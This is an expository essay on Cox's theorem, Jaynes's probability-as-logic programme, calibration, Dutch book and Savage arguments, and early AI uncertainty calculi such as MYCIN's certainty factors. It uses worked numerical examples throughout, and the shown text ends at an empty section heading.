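# Cox's theorem and causal models as foundations for artificial reasoning under uncertainty

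## What a formal foundation for reasoning would settle

Reasoning under uncertainty means drawing conclusions from information that leaves more than one answer open. A formal foundation for it has two parts, a set of rules for handling degrees of belief and an argument that a reasoner ought to follow them. Most scientists use the rules of probability. Cox's theorem, which the American physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, is one argument for these rules. It derives them from conditions on how credible a statement may be given stated information. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each describing how one variable arises from its causes. Such models add a way to work out what would happen if someone changed the system. Researchers in artificial intelligence, statistics and philosophy have long disagreed about whether the theorem and these models are the right basis for a machine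 that reasons.

### Propositions, probabilities and evidence

Probabilities attach to propositions, statements that are either true or false whether or not anyone knows which. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) recalls the mathematician Émile Borel's example of a coin that has been tossed but that nobody has looked at yet. The proposition "the coin shows heads" is already true or false, but a person can still reasonably be unsure of it. The probability she gives it, say 0.5, measures her information, not the state of the coin.

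The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three rules for probabilities. No probability is negative. A tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that every probability lies between 0 and 1, that the probabilities of a proposition and its denial add up to 1, and that logically equivalent propositions have equal probabilities.

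Nothing in these rules leads from the probability of A and the probability of B to the probability that both hold, and no formula in those two numbers could. With a coin, Hosni and Landes's argument for this is short. Heads and tails each have probability 0.5, so such a formula would have to give "heads and heads" the same value as "heads and tails". The first has probability 0.5 and the second is impossible. The missing ingredient is a conditional probability, written P(B | A): the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. With it, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The same conjunction taken in the other order is P(B) × P(A | B), and setting the two products equal gives Bayes' rule, here for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

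P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, of whom 90 test positive, and 9,900 are healthy, of whom 495 test positive. Of the 585 people who test positive, 90 are ill, so the probability of disease given a positive result is 90/585, or about 15%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure from the percentages: 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0585. Many people expect something near 90%, because they confuse the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result.

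The 1% in this calculation is the prior, the probability the reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. If the patient comes from a group in which 20% have the disease, the same positive result and the same arithmetic give a probability of about 82% (1,800 ill among 2,200 positives).

A reasoner learns the result in two steps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls zeroing and rescaling. The reasoner drops every possibility that the evidence rules out, here all the people who tested negative, and then scales up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1 again. The ratio between the surviving possibilities stays at 90 to 495. This procedure, called conditionalization, leaves the choice of prior open, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a day's fieldwork turns up a hundred ravens, all black. After conditionalization, some priors that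 obey every rule of probability make it more likely that the next raven will be black, and others make it less likely. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians want a further norm that keeps bias out, usually some version of the principle that a reasoner should spread probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. That principle has long been in dispute.

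### Coherent and badly calibrated

Coherence and calibration are separate properties of a reasoner's probabilities. The probabilities are coherent when they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. They are calibrated when they match how often things turn out true, so that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true.

One forecaster says every evening that the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and the chance of a dry day is 20%. Over 100 days it rains on 40, so his forecast is twice the observed frequency of rain. His two numbers add up to 1 each time, and if he was certain from the start that each day has an 80% chance of rain regardless of the days before, the rules of probability never required him to change his forecast. A second forecaster starts with her probability spread evenly over all possible long-run rates of rain. After n days, r of them wet,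 her forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), which after the same 100 days is 41/102, or about 40%. Both forecasters are coherent, and their forecasts differ only because they started with different priors.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves a theorem about any forecaster who makes a forecast each day, learns the outcome, and calculates every forecast from a single coherent set of probabilities. Such a forecaster must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, provided each day is selected using only information available the evening before.

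In Dawid's own illustration, a forecaster names a median each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a figure he thinks has an even chance of being too low. Suppose that over many days 80% of the maxima are above his medians. An onlooker would conclude that he forecasts too low. But by the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's maximum had an even chance of exceeding his median whatever had happened before, so he has to attribute the record to extraordinary luck. If he corrects his forecasts because of it, he departs from his original probabilities and is no longer coherent. Dawid called the implications for the theory of coherence destructive, and they are for anyone who hoped that coherence would bring self-correction.

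Dawid also showed that if a forecaster's prior covers a family of models that includes the true one, then under weak conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and will in fact be calibrated. The second forecaster above meets that condition if the days are independent of one another. Suppose instead that rain comes in spells, so that 70% of the days after a wet day are wet and only 20% of the days after a dry one. It still rains on 40% of days overall, so her forecasts of about 40% look excellent. But on days that follow rain, she still forecasts about 40% when the frequency is 70%. Calibration over the whole record can hide large errors of this kind. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is also well calibrated.

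### Three routes to the same rules

If coherence guarantees so little about the world, it needs some other justification. The oldest in common use is the Dutch book argument, which concerns betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) and Bruno de Finetti's work of 1937. The argument assumes that someone who gives a proposition the probability 0.75 will pay up to $75 for a ticket that is worth $100 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If she gives 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its denial, breaking the rule that the two add up to 1, she will pay $75 for a ticket on the first and $30 for a ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to collect $100 and loses $5 whatever happens. In general, anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees a loss. John Kemeny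 and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the rules.

The obvious reply is that she can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also covers an objection from the philosopher Alan Hájek. If she regards those prices as fair in both directions, she could sell the two tickets instead of buying them and make a certain $5. The mere possibility of a sure loss therefore cannot be what is wrong with her probabilities. The better reading, closer to Ramsey and de Finetti, is that the bets expose an inconsistency, since the two tickets together are certain to pay $100 and she has priced them at $105.

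In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage took a more ambitious approach, assuming no probabilities or prices, only preferences among acts. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. The axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out in full, require among other things that the agent can rank all acts consistently, that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to the choice between them, and that the size of a prize does not affect which event the agent would rather stake it on. Savage proved from these axioms that there is exactly one set of probabilities, together with a scale of values for outcomes (a utility function, fixed except for its zero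 point and unit), for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up over the states. The proof rests on the idea that someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails evidently thinks heads more likely.

Savage's theorem reaches its strong conclusion by requiring the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These assignments include "acts" that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll even when it does not rain. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, therefore describe the agent in Savage's system as idealised.

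Both arguments depend on what an agent wants. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objected that they are supposed to support a standard for belief, yet they rely on a link between beliefs and preferences, and preferences do not clearly belong to the question of what it is reasonable to believe. Cox's derivation needs neither bets nor preferences. It starts from the plausibility of a proposition, meaning how credible the proposition is given stated information, without assuming that plausibilities obey the rules of probability, and determines which ways of combining plausibilities are compatible with logic. This makes it attractive for machines, because Cox's conditions could apply to a program that ranks diagnoses even if the program places no bets and has nothing one would want to call a preference.

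James Joyce's 1998 argument for probability, like Cox's, does without bets. It relies on accuracy, which the bettor above can illustrate. Suppose we score her probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, counting 1 for true and 0 for false. With 0.75 for the proposition and 0.30 for its negation, her penalty is 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 1.0525 if it is false. With 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, it would have been 0.15125 or 1.05125, lower in both cases. She could have known before learning whether the proposition was true that the second pair was closer to the truth. So even if every objection to Cox's theorem succeeded, probability would still have arguments in its favour, and a defender of Cox has to show what his argument adds to the others.

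These arguments all concern what to believe, or what to choose given one's beliefs, and none of them shows how to find out what an action will do. Suppose that 40% of the patients who take a drug recover, compared with 60% of those who don't. If doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, it may still be helping everyone who takes it. The recovery rates describe the patients who happened to take the drug and those who didn't, but whether the drug helps depends on what would happen if someone intervened to give or withhold it regardless of how ill the patient was. Researchers developed structural causal models to answer questions about interventions like this.

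### Four uses of a foundation

People who call probability or causal modelling the foundation of reasoning may have any of four uses in mind. Much of the disagreement about Cox's theorem comes from confusing these uses.

A foundation can serve as an ideal for judging reasoners, and the fact that nobody meets it is no objection. The rules of probability require perfectly consistent probabilities of unlimited precision, and probability 1 for every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Bayesian epistemology records several replies in defence of the ideal, including that people can sensibly strive for a standard they cannot reach, and that theorists can remove the idealisations one at a time, as scientists do with frictionless planes. Whether the rules can serve as an ideal depends on whether the argument for them is sound.

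For an engineer, a foundation is more likely to be a design for a system that stores probabilities or a causal model and calculates with them. The amount of computation then matters a great deal, because thirty yes-or-no propositions have more than a billion combinations of truth values, and each further proposition doubles the number. Hosni and Landes describe Bayesian networks, which reduce the calculation by exploiting the independence of some propositions from others, as a popular tool in artificial intelligence. A sound theorem about ideal reasoners gives an engineer a reason to want such a system but doesn't guarantee that one will run.

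A formal foundation would also provide a test that someone can run on a finished system without knowing how it works inside. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish two standards for human judgment that apply directly to such systems: coherence and agreement with the truth. Testing coherence requires no answer key. An examiner can obtain a system's probability for a proposition and, separately, for its denial. Answers of 0.75 and 0.30 reveal a fault because they sum to more than 1, even if nobody will learn the truth for twenty years. But a forecaster who always gives a proposition 80% and its denial 20% passes, so a pass is weak evidence of reliability until someone also compares the probabilities with outcomes.

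The most demanding use of such a theorem is as a premise in a safety argument, a reasoned case that a system will not do serious harm. The argument might take this form: any agent that meets certain conditions behaves in a certain way; this system meets the conditions; therefore it will behave in that way. The theorem supplies only the first step. Someone still has to establish the second for an actual machine, by inspection or testing, and the guaranteed behaviour has to be the behaviour that matters for safety. Savage's result shows that it may not be. An agent that satisfies his axioms acts as if it maximised some utility function, but the axioms place almost no restriction on which one, so a system that steadily pursues an end its makers would abhor can satisfy them as well as one that serves its users faithfully. Coherence therefore does not ensure alignment, the property that an AI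 system pursues the ends its developers or users intend, though it could make a system easier to predict for someone who already knew its probabilities and what it valued.

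## 1946 to 2003: Cox and Jaynes derive probability from plausibility

Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, began with a weakness in the frequency theory of probability, which defines a probability as a proportion in a long series of trials. On this theory, if a box holds two white balls and one black ball, the probability of drawing white is 2/3 because two thirds of the draws come out white. The rules of probability follow from arithmetic on these proportions. But Cox (1946) pointed out in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation* that people also use those rules where no series of trials exists.

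One of his examples came from pure mathematics. Mathematicians had proved that every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most eight cubes, but the minimum number of cubes that would always be enough could have been anything from four to eight. Calculations showed that numbers needing eight cubes stop appearing early and numbers needing seven a little later. Those needing six become rare, with only two among the last 2,000 numbers below a million. G. H. Hardy concluded that the minimum was almost certainly not eight or seven, and probably not six. The minimum is a fixed number, so Hardy's "probably" cannot refer to a frequency, yet his reasoning looks like any other reasoning from evidence.

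John Maynard Keynes had already treated probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion, but he took several of its rules as axioms. Cox found those axioms too complicated to be starting points, as if Euclid had listed Pythagoras's theorem among the axioms of geometry. He wanted to derive the rules from assumptions that people would accept by common sense, without thinking of balls, dice or repeated trials.

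### Two assumptions

Let (A | X) be the plausibility of proposition A given information X. Plausibility is a number, and a larger number means a more credible proposition. Nothing else about the scale is fixed yet. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) compared this freedom to the choice between expressing a staircase's steepness as an angle and as the ratio of rise to run. He was looking for principles that hold on every scale.

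Using a single number for plausibility assumes that any two propositions can be compared, so that either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, a tutorial on the theorem and its critics, calls this arguably the deepest division between Bayesians and their rivals, some of whom use a pair of numbers. The scheme also covers only propositions, which are either true or false. For example, someone who has only seen Jim sitting down can find "Jim is over six feet tall" more or less plausible. "Jim is tall" may be partly true, and a degree of truth is different from a degree of plausibility.

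Cox's first assumption is that the plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A:

(not-A | X) = S(A | X)

S is a function yet to be determined. Cox's reason was that any argument that makes a conclusion more credible makes its denial less credible, and he thought every school of probability could agree on this.

The second assumption concerns "A and B". Its plausibility depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A:

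(A and B | X) = F[(A | X), (B | A, X)]

Since "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", one can also start with B and then consider A given B. Cox illustrated the assumption with the medieval traveller Sir John Mandeville, who reported that Noah's Ark was still visible on Mount Ararat. To believe him, one must first find it plausible that he wrote from memory and did not make the story up, then that his memory was sound, given that he wrote from memory, and finally that he or his informants really saw the Ark, given both.

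Other choices are possible. Van Horn, following the engineer Myron Tribus, considers every way of calculating the plausibility of "A and B" from some or all of four numbers: the plausibilities of A, of B, of A given B, and of B given A. After allowing for symmetry, nine candidates remain. Five of them lead to contradictions or absurdities. One of these five uses only the separate plausibilities of A and B, and it fails for much the same reason as it did with the coin. Van Horn admits that no compelling argument singles out Cox's choice among the remaining four, and recommends it as the simplest.

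### Why "and" becomes multiplication

Let x be the plausibility that Mandeville wrote from memory, y the plausibility that his memory was sound given that he did, and z the plausibility that someone really saw the Ark given both. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of all three together. A reasoner can combine the second and third propositions first, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in the first. Or the reasoner can combine the first and second, which gives F(x, y), and then bring in the third. The three propositions make the same joint claim either way, so the results must agree:

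F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Mathematicians call this the associativity equation. It excludes many rules that look reasonable at first, such as averaging. Suppose that x, y and z are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging y and z gives 0.5, and averaging that with x gives 0.65. Averaging x and y first gives 0.7, and averaging that with z gives 0.55. Multiplication gives 0.192 with either grouping.

Cox showed that, for smooth functions, multiplication is essentially the only solution. His 1961 proof uses calculus. Write F₁ for the rate at which F changes with its first argument, F₂ for the rate at which it changes with its second, and G for the ratio F₂/F₁. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and with respect to y gives two equations, and dividing one by the other leaves

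G(x, F(y, z)) × F₁(y, z) = G(x, y)

Multiplying both sides by G(y, z) gives

G(x, F(y, z)) × F₂(y, z) = G(x, y) × G(y, z)

Cox then differentiated the first of these with respect to z and the second with respect to y. The left-hand sides come out identical, because the order in which one differentiates a smooth function makes no difference. The right-hand side of the first equation does not contain z, so its derivative is zero. The derivative of the other right-hand side must therefore be zero too, which means that G(x, y) × G(y, z) does not depend on y. For y to cancel, G(u, v) must have the form a × H(u)/H(v), where a is a constant and H is a function of one variable. Integrating, and substituting the result into the associativity equation to show that a = 1, gives

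C × w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)

Here w is a function that rescales plausibilities and C is a constant. After rescaling, F is multiplication.

To find C, let B be the same proposition as A. "A and A" is just A, so C must equal the rescaled plausibility of A given A, which is the value for certainty. That value can be any positive number. It is 10 when people speak of "three chances in ten" and 100 when they use percentages. Setting it to 1 gives the product rule of probability: the value for "A and B" is the value for A times the value for B given A.

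The calculation requires F to be twice differentiable, meaning that its graph has no jumps or corners and its slopes also vary smoothly. The idea of plausibility does not obviously require this. The mathematician János Aczél later reached the same result for any continuous function that strictly increases in both arguments, so that the conjunction becomes more plausible whenever one ingredient does and the other stays the same. Cox did not state this condition, but Van Horn found that the 1946 proof implicitly depends on F either strictly increasing in both arguments or strictly decreasing in both. The 1961 proof shows why some such condition is needed, because G has F₁ in its denominator and is undefined wherever F₁ is zero.

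Without strict increase, the associativity equation has other solutions. For example, a reasoner could give "A and B" the smaller of the two numbers. This rule satisfies the equation and gives the Mandeville story 0.4 however the propositions are grouped. But the story stays at 0.4 even if new evidence raises y from 0.6 to 0.7. Many people find that unreasonable, though it doesn't contradict logic, and no rescaling turns the rule into multiplication.

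Cox also assumed that the associativity equation holds for all values of x, y and z, but his argument establishes it only for values that some three propositions actually have. Joseph Halpern later used this gap to construct a counterexample, and Van Horn's version closes it with an extra assumption.

### The rule for "not"

From here on, plausibilities are on the rescaled measure, where certainty is 1 and the plausibility of "A and B" is a product of plausibilities. Denying a proposition twice restores it, so S(S(x)) = x. Cox noted that this is a weak condition. Both S(x) = 1 − x and S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) satisfy it.

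A stronger condition comes from working out one proposition in two ways, as in the case of "and". Take the proposition that it will rain without wind. A reasoner can start from rain and multiply by the plausibility of no wind given rain. The reasoner can also start from "not both rain and wind" and multiply by the plausibility of rain given that. If y is the plausibility of rain and x that of rain and wind together, Van Horn's version of the proof requires the two answers to agree:

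y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

Suppose that rain has plausibility 0.5 and wind given rain has 0.4, so that rain and wind together have 0.2. A reasoner can calculate the plausibility of rain without wind by two routes, using a function S that turns the plausibility of a proposition into that of its negation. With S(x) = 1 − x, the first route multiplies the plausibility of rain by that of no wind given rain, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. On the second route, "not both" has 0.8, no rain given "not both" has 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and rain given "not both" has 0.375, so the result is again 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. With S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), the routes give about 0.214 and 0.222, so the reasoner assigns two different plausibilities to the same proposition.

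Cox solved a similar equation by again assuming that the function has second derivatives. The solutions are all of one form, in which r is a constant:

xʳ + S(x)ʳ = 1

Raising every plausibility to the power r preserves the product rule and makes the plausibilities of a proposition and its denial add up to 1. Van Horn gets the same result without using derivatives. He assumes that S is nonincreasing and derives its continuity from his other requirements.

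The rule for "or" needs no further assumption, because "A or B" means the same as "not (not-A and not-B)". Applying the rules for "and" and "not" gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Also, if exactly one of W propositions must be true and all are equally plausible, each has probability 1/W. For the box with three balls, this gives white a probability of 2/3, which is the frequency theorist's answer, without requiring a series of draws.

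### The same reasoning on another scale

Cox proved that a reasoner who meets the conditions uses numbers isomorphic to probability, meaning that a one-to-one rescaling turns them into probabilities. The numbers need not be probabilities themselves, and Cox observed that the square of a probability would serve as a measure just as well.

Suppose someone reports the square of each probability. If the probability of A is 0.6, she reports 0.36 for A and 0.16 for not-A. The two add up to only 0.52, but she can always get one from the other by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and squaring the result. Her rule for "and" is ordinary multiplication. If the probability of B given A is 0.5, she reports 0.25 for B given A and 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 for "A and B", which is the square of its probability, 0.3. She ranks all propositions in the same order as someone who reports probabilities, and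 anyone who knows her scale can recover the probabilities by taking square roots.

If she used her numbers as prices, she would be open to a Dutch book, because she would sell $100 tickets on A and on not-A for $52 together. The betting argument fixes both the rules and the scale, while Cox's argument fixes only the rules. If a person who multiplies for "and" gives 0.75 to a proposition and 0.30 to its denial, the two answers are therefore consistent with Cox's conditions, because they satisfy his equation with r at about 1.09. On her scale an even chance would be about 0.53. To show that she is inconsistent by Cox's conditions, an examiner needs a second answer that does not fit the same scale, such as 0.5 for each side of a coin that she considers fair.

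### Jaynes's robot

Edwin Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, turned Cox's result into a programme for all scientific inference. He began lecturing on it at Stanford in 1956 and worked on the resulting book for the rest of his life. Larry Bretthorst edited the book, which was published after Jaynes's death as *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 2003).

The book opens with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. He immediately concludes that the man is a thief. The conclusion is not a deduction, because the man could be the owner, on his way home from a masquerade without his key, rescuing his stock after a passing lorry threw a stone through the window. Jaynes asks why the conclusion is still so strong. Part of the answer is experience, since policemen who met such scenes every night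 and always found the man innocent would soon learn to ignore them.

To answer the question, Jaynes imagined building a robot that reasons about propositions, and he asked what rules its designer should give it. Talking about a robot let him set aside how people actually think. He laid down a short list of requirements, which he called desiderata because they are design goals and make no claim that anything is true:

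- The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
- Its reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. If new information makes A more plausible, for example, it makes not-A less plausible.
- If it can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route gives the same result.
- It uses all the relevant evidence it has and does not discard some of it to suit a conclusion.
- It assigns the same plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge.

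Jaynes's first three requirements serve the same purpose as Cox's assumptions, and he derives the product and sum rules from them much as Cox did. The other two govern the robot's inputs to those rules.

Ordinary logic then becomes the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. If A implies B and A is certain, the rules make B certain. They also cover the weaker patterns of reasoning that the mathematician George Pólya had described only in words. Let A be "it will start to rain by 10 a.m." and B "the sky will cloud over before 10", and suppose A implies B. If the robot gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.4, seeing clouds raises the probability of rain to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If the robot instead learns that there will be no rain by 10, the probability of clouds falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Jaynes warned that "implies" here is a logical relation, not a causal one, since rain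 at 10 implies earlier clouds but does not cause them.

This is what Jaynes meant by probability as extended logic. In the preface to a 1996 draft of his book, he called the rules of probability "uniquely valid principles of logic in general" and claimed that any rules whose results conflict with them must violate an elementary requirement of rationality. Many Bayesians have since taken up the claim. The forum essay *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* argues from Cox's theorem that Bayesian statistics is the right tool whenever researchers want to know what to conclude and how certain to be, a position it calls strong Bayesianism.

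The proof does not fully support the claim. It fixes the rules only up to a change of scale, which does little harm. More seriously, some of its requirements go beyond consistency. A robot that always gives "A and B" the smaller of the two plausibilities gets the same answer however it groups propositions. It is excluded by a judgement about how plausibility ought to respond to evidence. Jaynes counted that judgement as common sense, but someone who does not share it has no reason to accept his conclusion.

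### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem constrains how plausibilities fit together but fixes almost none of their values. It assigns 1 to tautologies and 0 to contradictions. For other propositions, its rules only derive some probabilities from others. The two rain forecasters who started from different priors both satisfy all of Cox's conditions.

Jaynes regarded the principles for assigning probabilities as "fully half of probability theory" and complained that they were missing from the standard axioms, which Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933. *Rigorizing and Extending Cox–Jaynes* (2015), by Terenin and Draper, lists Kolmogorov's axioms, Bruno de Finetti's theory of betting and the work of Cox and Jaynes as the main modern foundations of probability. Jaynes's fifth requirement supplies part of what he found missing from Kolmogorov's axioms, since a robot that knows nothing to tell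 the possibilities apart must give them equal probabilities. For cases where the robot does know something, he proposed maximum entropy. Among all the assignments that fit the known facts, the robot chooses the one with the highest entropy, a mathematical measure of how evenly probability is spread.

These are additions to Cox's theorem, and they do not always work. One of Jaynes's methods, for example, requires the prior to stay the same under changes to the problem that should make no difference to an ignorant reasoner. Van Horn notes that with too few such changes, several priors meet the requirement, and with too many, there may be none that do. By 2003, statisticians had proposed many ways to represent ignorance but had not agreed on one. Van Horn thought this need not be a serious obstacle in practice, citing the rapid spread of Bayesian methods among scientists.

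A reasoner also needs a list of possibilities. The statistician Glenn Shafer asked whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about it might list two possibilities, life and no life, and give each a probability of 1/2. She might equally list three: life, planets without life, and no planets. Spreading probability evenly over these gives life only 1/3, which Shafer considered inconsistent. Van Horn replies that the lists express different states of information, because someone who writes the second list knows that life needs planets. This removes the inconsistency, but it also means that the choice of list carries information, and Cox's conditions don't determine which list a machine should use.

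An incomplete list of hypotheses does more damage. If the policeman considers only different kinds of thief, the probability that the man is a thief is 1 from the start, and it stays at 1 even when the man produces the deeds to the shop. Each step of the policeman's reasoning obeys the product and sum rules, but those rules can only distribute probability among the hypotheses he already has, and he has left out the possibility that the man is the innocent owner.

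Finally, the theorem doesn't give a reasoner any goals. A policeman and a thief's lookout could use the same evidence and probabilities, one to decide whether to make an arrest and the other to decide when to run. Suppose the policeman considers the whole range of explanations and puts the probability of theft at 0.95. Whether he should arrest the man depends on how much worse it is to arrest an innocent shopkeeper than to let a thief go. Count letting a thief go as a loss of 1. If arresting an innocent man is ten times worse, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for an arrest and 0.95 for letting him go, so the policeman should arrest him. If it is thirty times worse, the expected loss of an arrest is 1.5, so he should not. Jaynes covered such choices in separate chapters on decision theory.

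## 1969 to 1988: artificial intelligence rejects probability and returns to it

While Jaynes was working out how an imaginary robot ought to reason, most researchers who wrote real reasoning programs had decided to do without probability. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted programs to store knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce plans from them, considered attaching a probability to every sentence. They objected that it was unclear how to assign probabilities to statements about "all" or "some" things in a way that matched people's actual conviction, and that people ordinarily lack the information that numerical probabilities require. They concluded that a formalism requiring numbers throughout could not express what people know in ordinary situations, though they accepted that programs would eventually have to handle statements about the probabilities of events.

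One of McCarthy and Hayes's examples was a man who looks up a number in the telephone book and dials it. He will normally get through, but someone may have torn out the page or the telephone system may have broken down, and no list of exceptions is ever complete. They suggested letting a program conclude that something is "probably" true, with no number attached. A conclusion that followed from several probable statements would itself be probable. This rule fails over a long argument. If a plan needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 35%. McCarthy and Hayes foresaw that a program might derive both "probably A" and "probably not A", and warned that the ideas might prove useless.

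The full joint distribution of n yes-or-no variables gives a probability to each of the 2ⁿ combinations of answers. Since these probabilities add up to 1, it takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to specify them all. For one disease and 20 symptoms that is 2,097,151 numbers. No doctor could supply so many, and most of the combinations would never appear in a hospital's records.

Some designers of medical programs avoided this problem by assuming that symptoms are independent of one another once the patient's disease is known. A program for one disease and 20 symptoms then needs only 41 numbers: the prior probability of the disease, and the probability of each symptom with and without it. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, a later review of the period, David Heckerman calls this scheme "idiot Bayes". It made the programs practical to build, but the independence assumption was often false, as was the further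 assumption that each patient has exactly one of the listed diseases.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed a different calculus in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended treatment. MYCIN stored medical knowledge as rules. For example, a rule might conclude that an organism is *Staphylococcus* if it is gram-positive (it holds a standard laboratory stain) and grows in clumps. Each rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change one's belief in the conclusion, with 0 meaning no change.

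When two rules with positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them into a single factor:

x + y − xy

In Heckerman's example, Dr Watson telephones Sherlock Holmes at work to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of 0.5. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, also reports the alarm, and her call has a factor of 0.9. MYCIN combines two positive factors by adding them and subtracting their product, which gives 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. If one factor is positive and the other negative, MYCIN adds them and divides by 1 minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.8 and −0.5 give 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. MYCIN multiplies factors along a chain of rules. The rule from alarm to burglary has a factor of 0.99, so the two calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

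Certainty factors were attractive because a doctor could add one rule at a time without revising the others, and the number of factors grew with the number of rules. Shortliffe and Buchanan justified the factors by showing that MYCIN performed as well as experts in the field, and certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based programs. But this result does not show how much of MYCIN's performance came from the arithmetic and how much from the medical knowledge in the rules.

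### Independence assumptions behind the arithmetic

Shortliffe and Buchanan had originally defined a positive certainty factor as the fraction of the distance from the prior to 1 that the evidence covers, and a negative factor as the fraction of the distance to 0. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that this definition makes the result depend on the order of the evidence, although MYCIN's designers had required that order make no difference. For example, if a hypothesis has a prior of 0.4 and two findings have factors of 0.7 and −0.5, applying the favourable finding first raises the probability to 0.82, and the unfavourable one then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

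Heckerman therefore started from the properties the designers wanted and looked for definitions that had them. Every definition that works is a function of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One of them exactly reproduces MYCIN's rule for combining evidence. For a ratio L of 1 or more, it sets the factor at 1 − 1/L. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. For independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood ratios, which gives 20, so the combined factor is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95.

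The numbers could also be misleading. A certainty factor of 0.94 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 17. If Holmes starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that a burglar is in his house, the calls raise it to about 17 in 10,000. Someone who reads the 0.94 as a probability overstates the danger several hundred times.

The multiplication is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN's designers introduced the factors to escape the independence assumptions of idiot Bayes, but unknowingly adopted stronger ones. With more than two competing hypotheses, these assumptions are nearly impossible to satisfy. Suppose an aircraft may be an airliner, a light propeller plane or a fighter, and that speed and size vary independently within each type. Among the aircraft that are not fighters, a fast one is probably an airliner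 and therefore probably large, so speed and size are not independent when the fighter hypothesis is false.

In practice the arithmetic counted the same evidence several times. If the radio, the television and a newspaper each report thousands of deaths from a nuclear accident, and each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, the three combine to 0.936. The result is the same even if all three took the story from a single telephone interview, in which case the combined factor should stay near 0.6.

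Holmes's alarm shows a different failure. He remembers that earthquakes can set it off, turns on the radio and hears a report of an earthquake. His belief that the alarm is ringing should go up and his belief in a burglary should go down, since the earthquake explains the alarm. MYCIN's rules instead pass the increase from earthquake to alarm to burglary, and with Heckerman's factors the figure for burglary rises from 0.94 to 0.99. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary does not help, because the news would then lower Holmes's belief in a burglary even if nobody had telephoned. An accurate set of rules would need a separate rule for every combination of calls and newscasts, and the number of combinations again grows exponentially.

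### Belief functions, possibility and fuzzy truth

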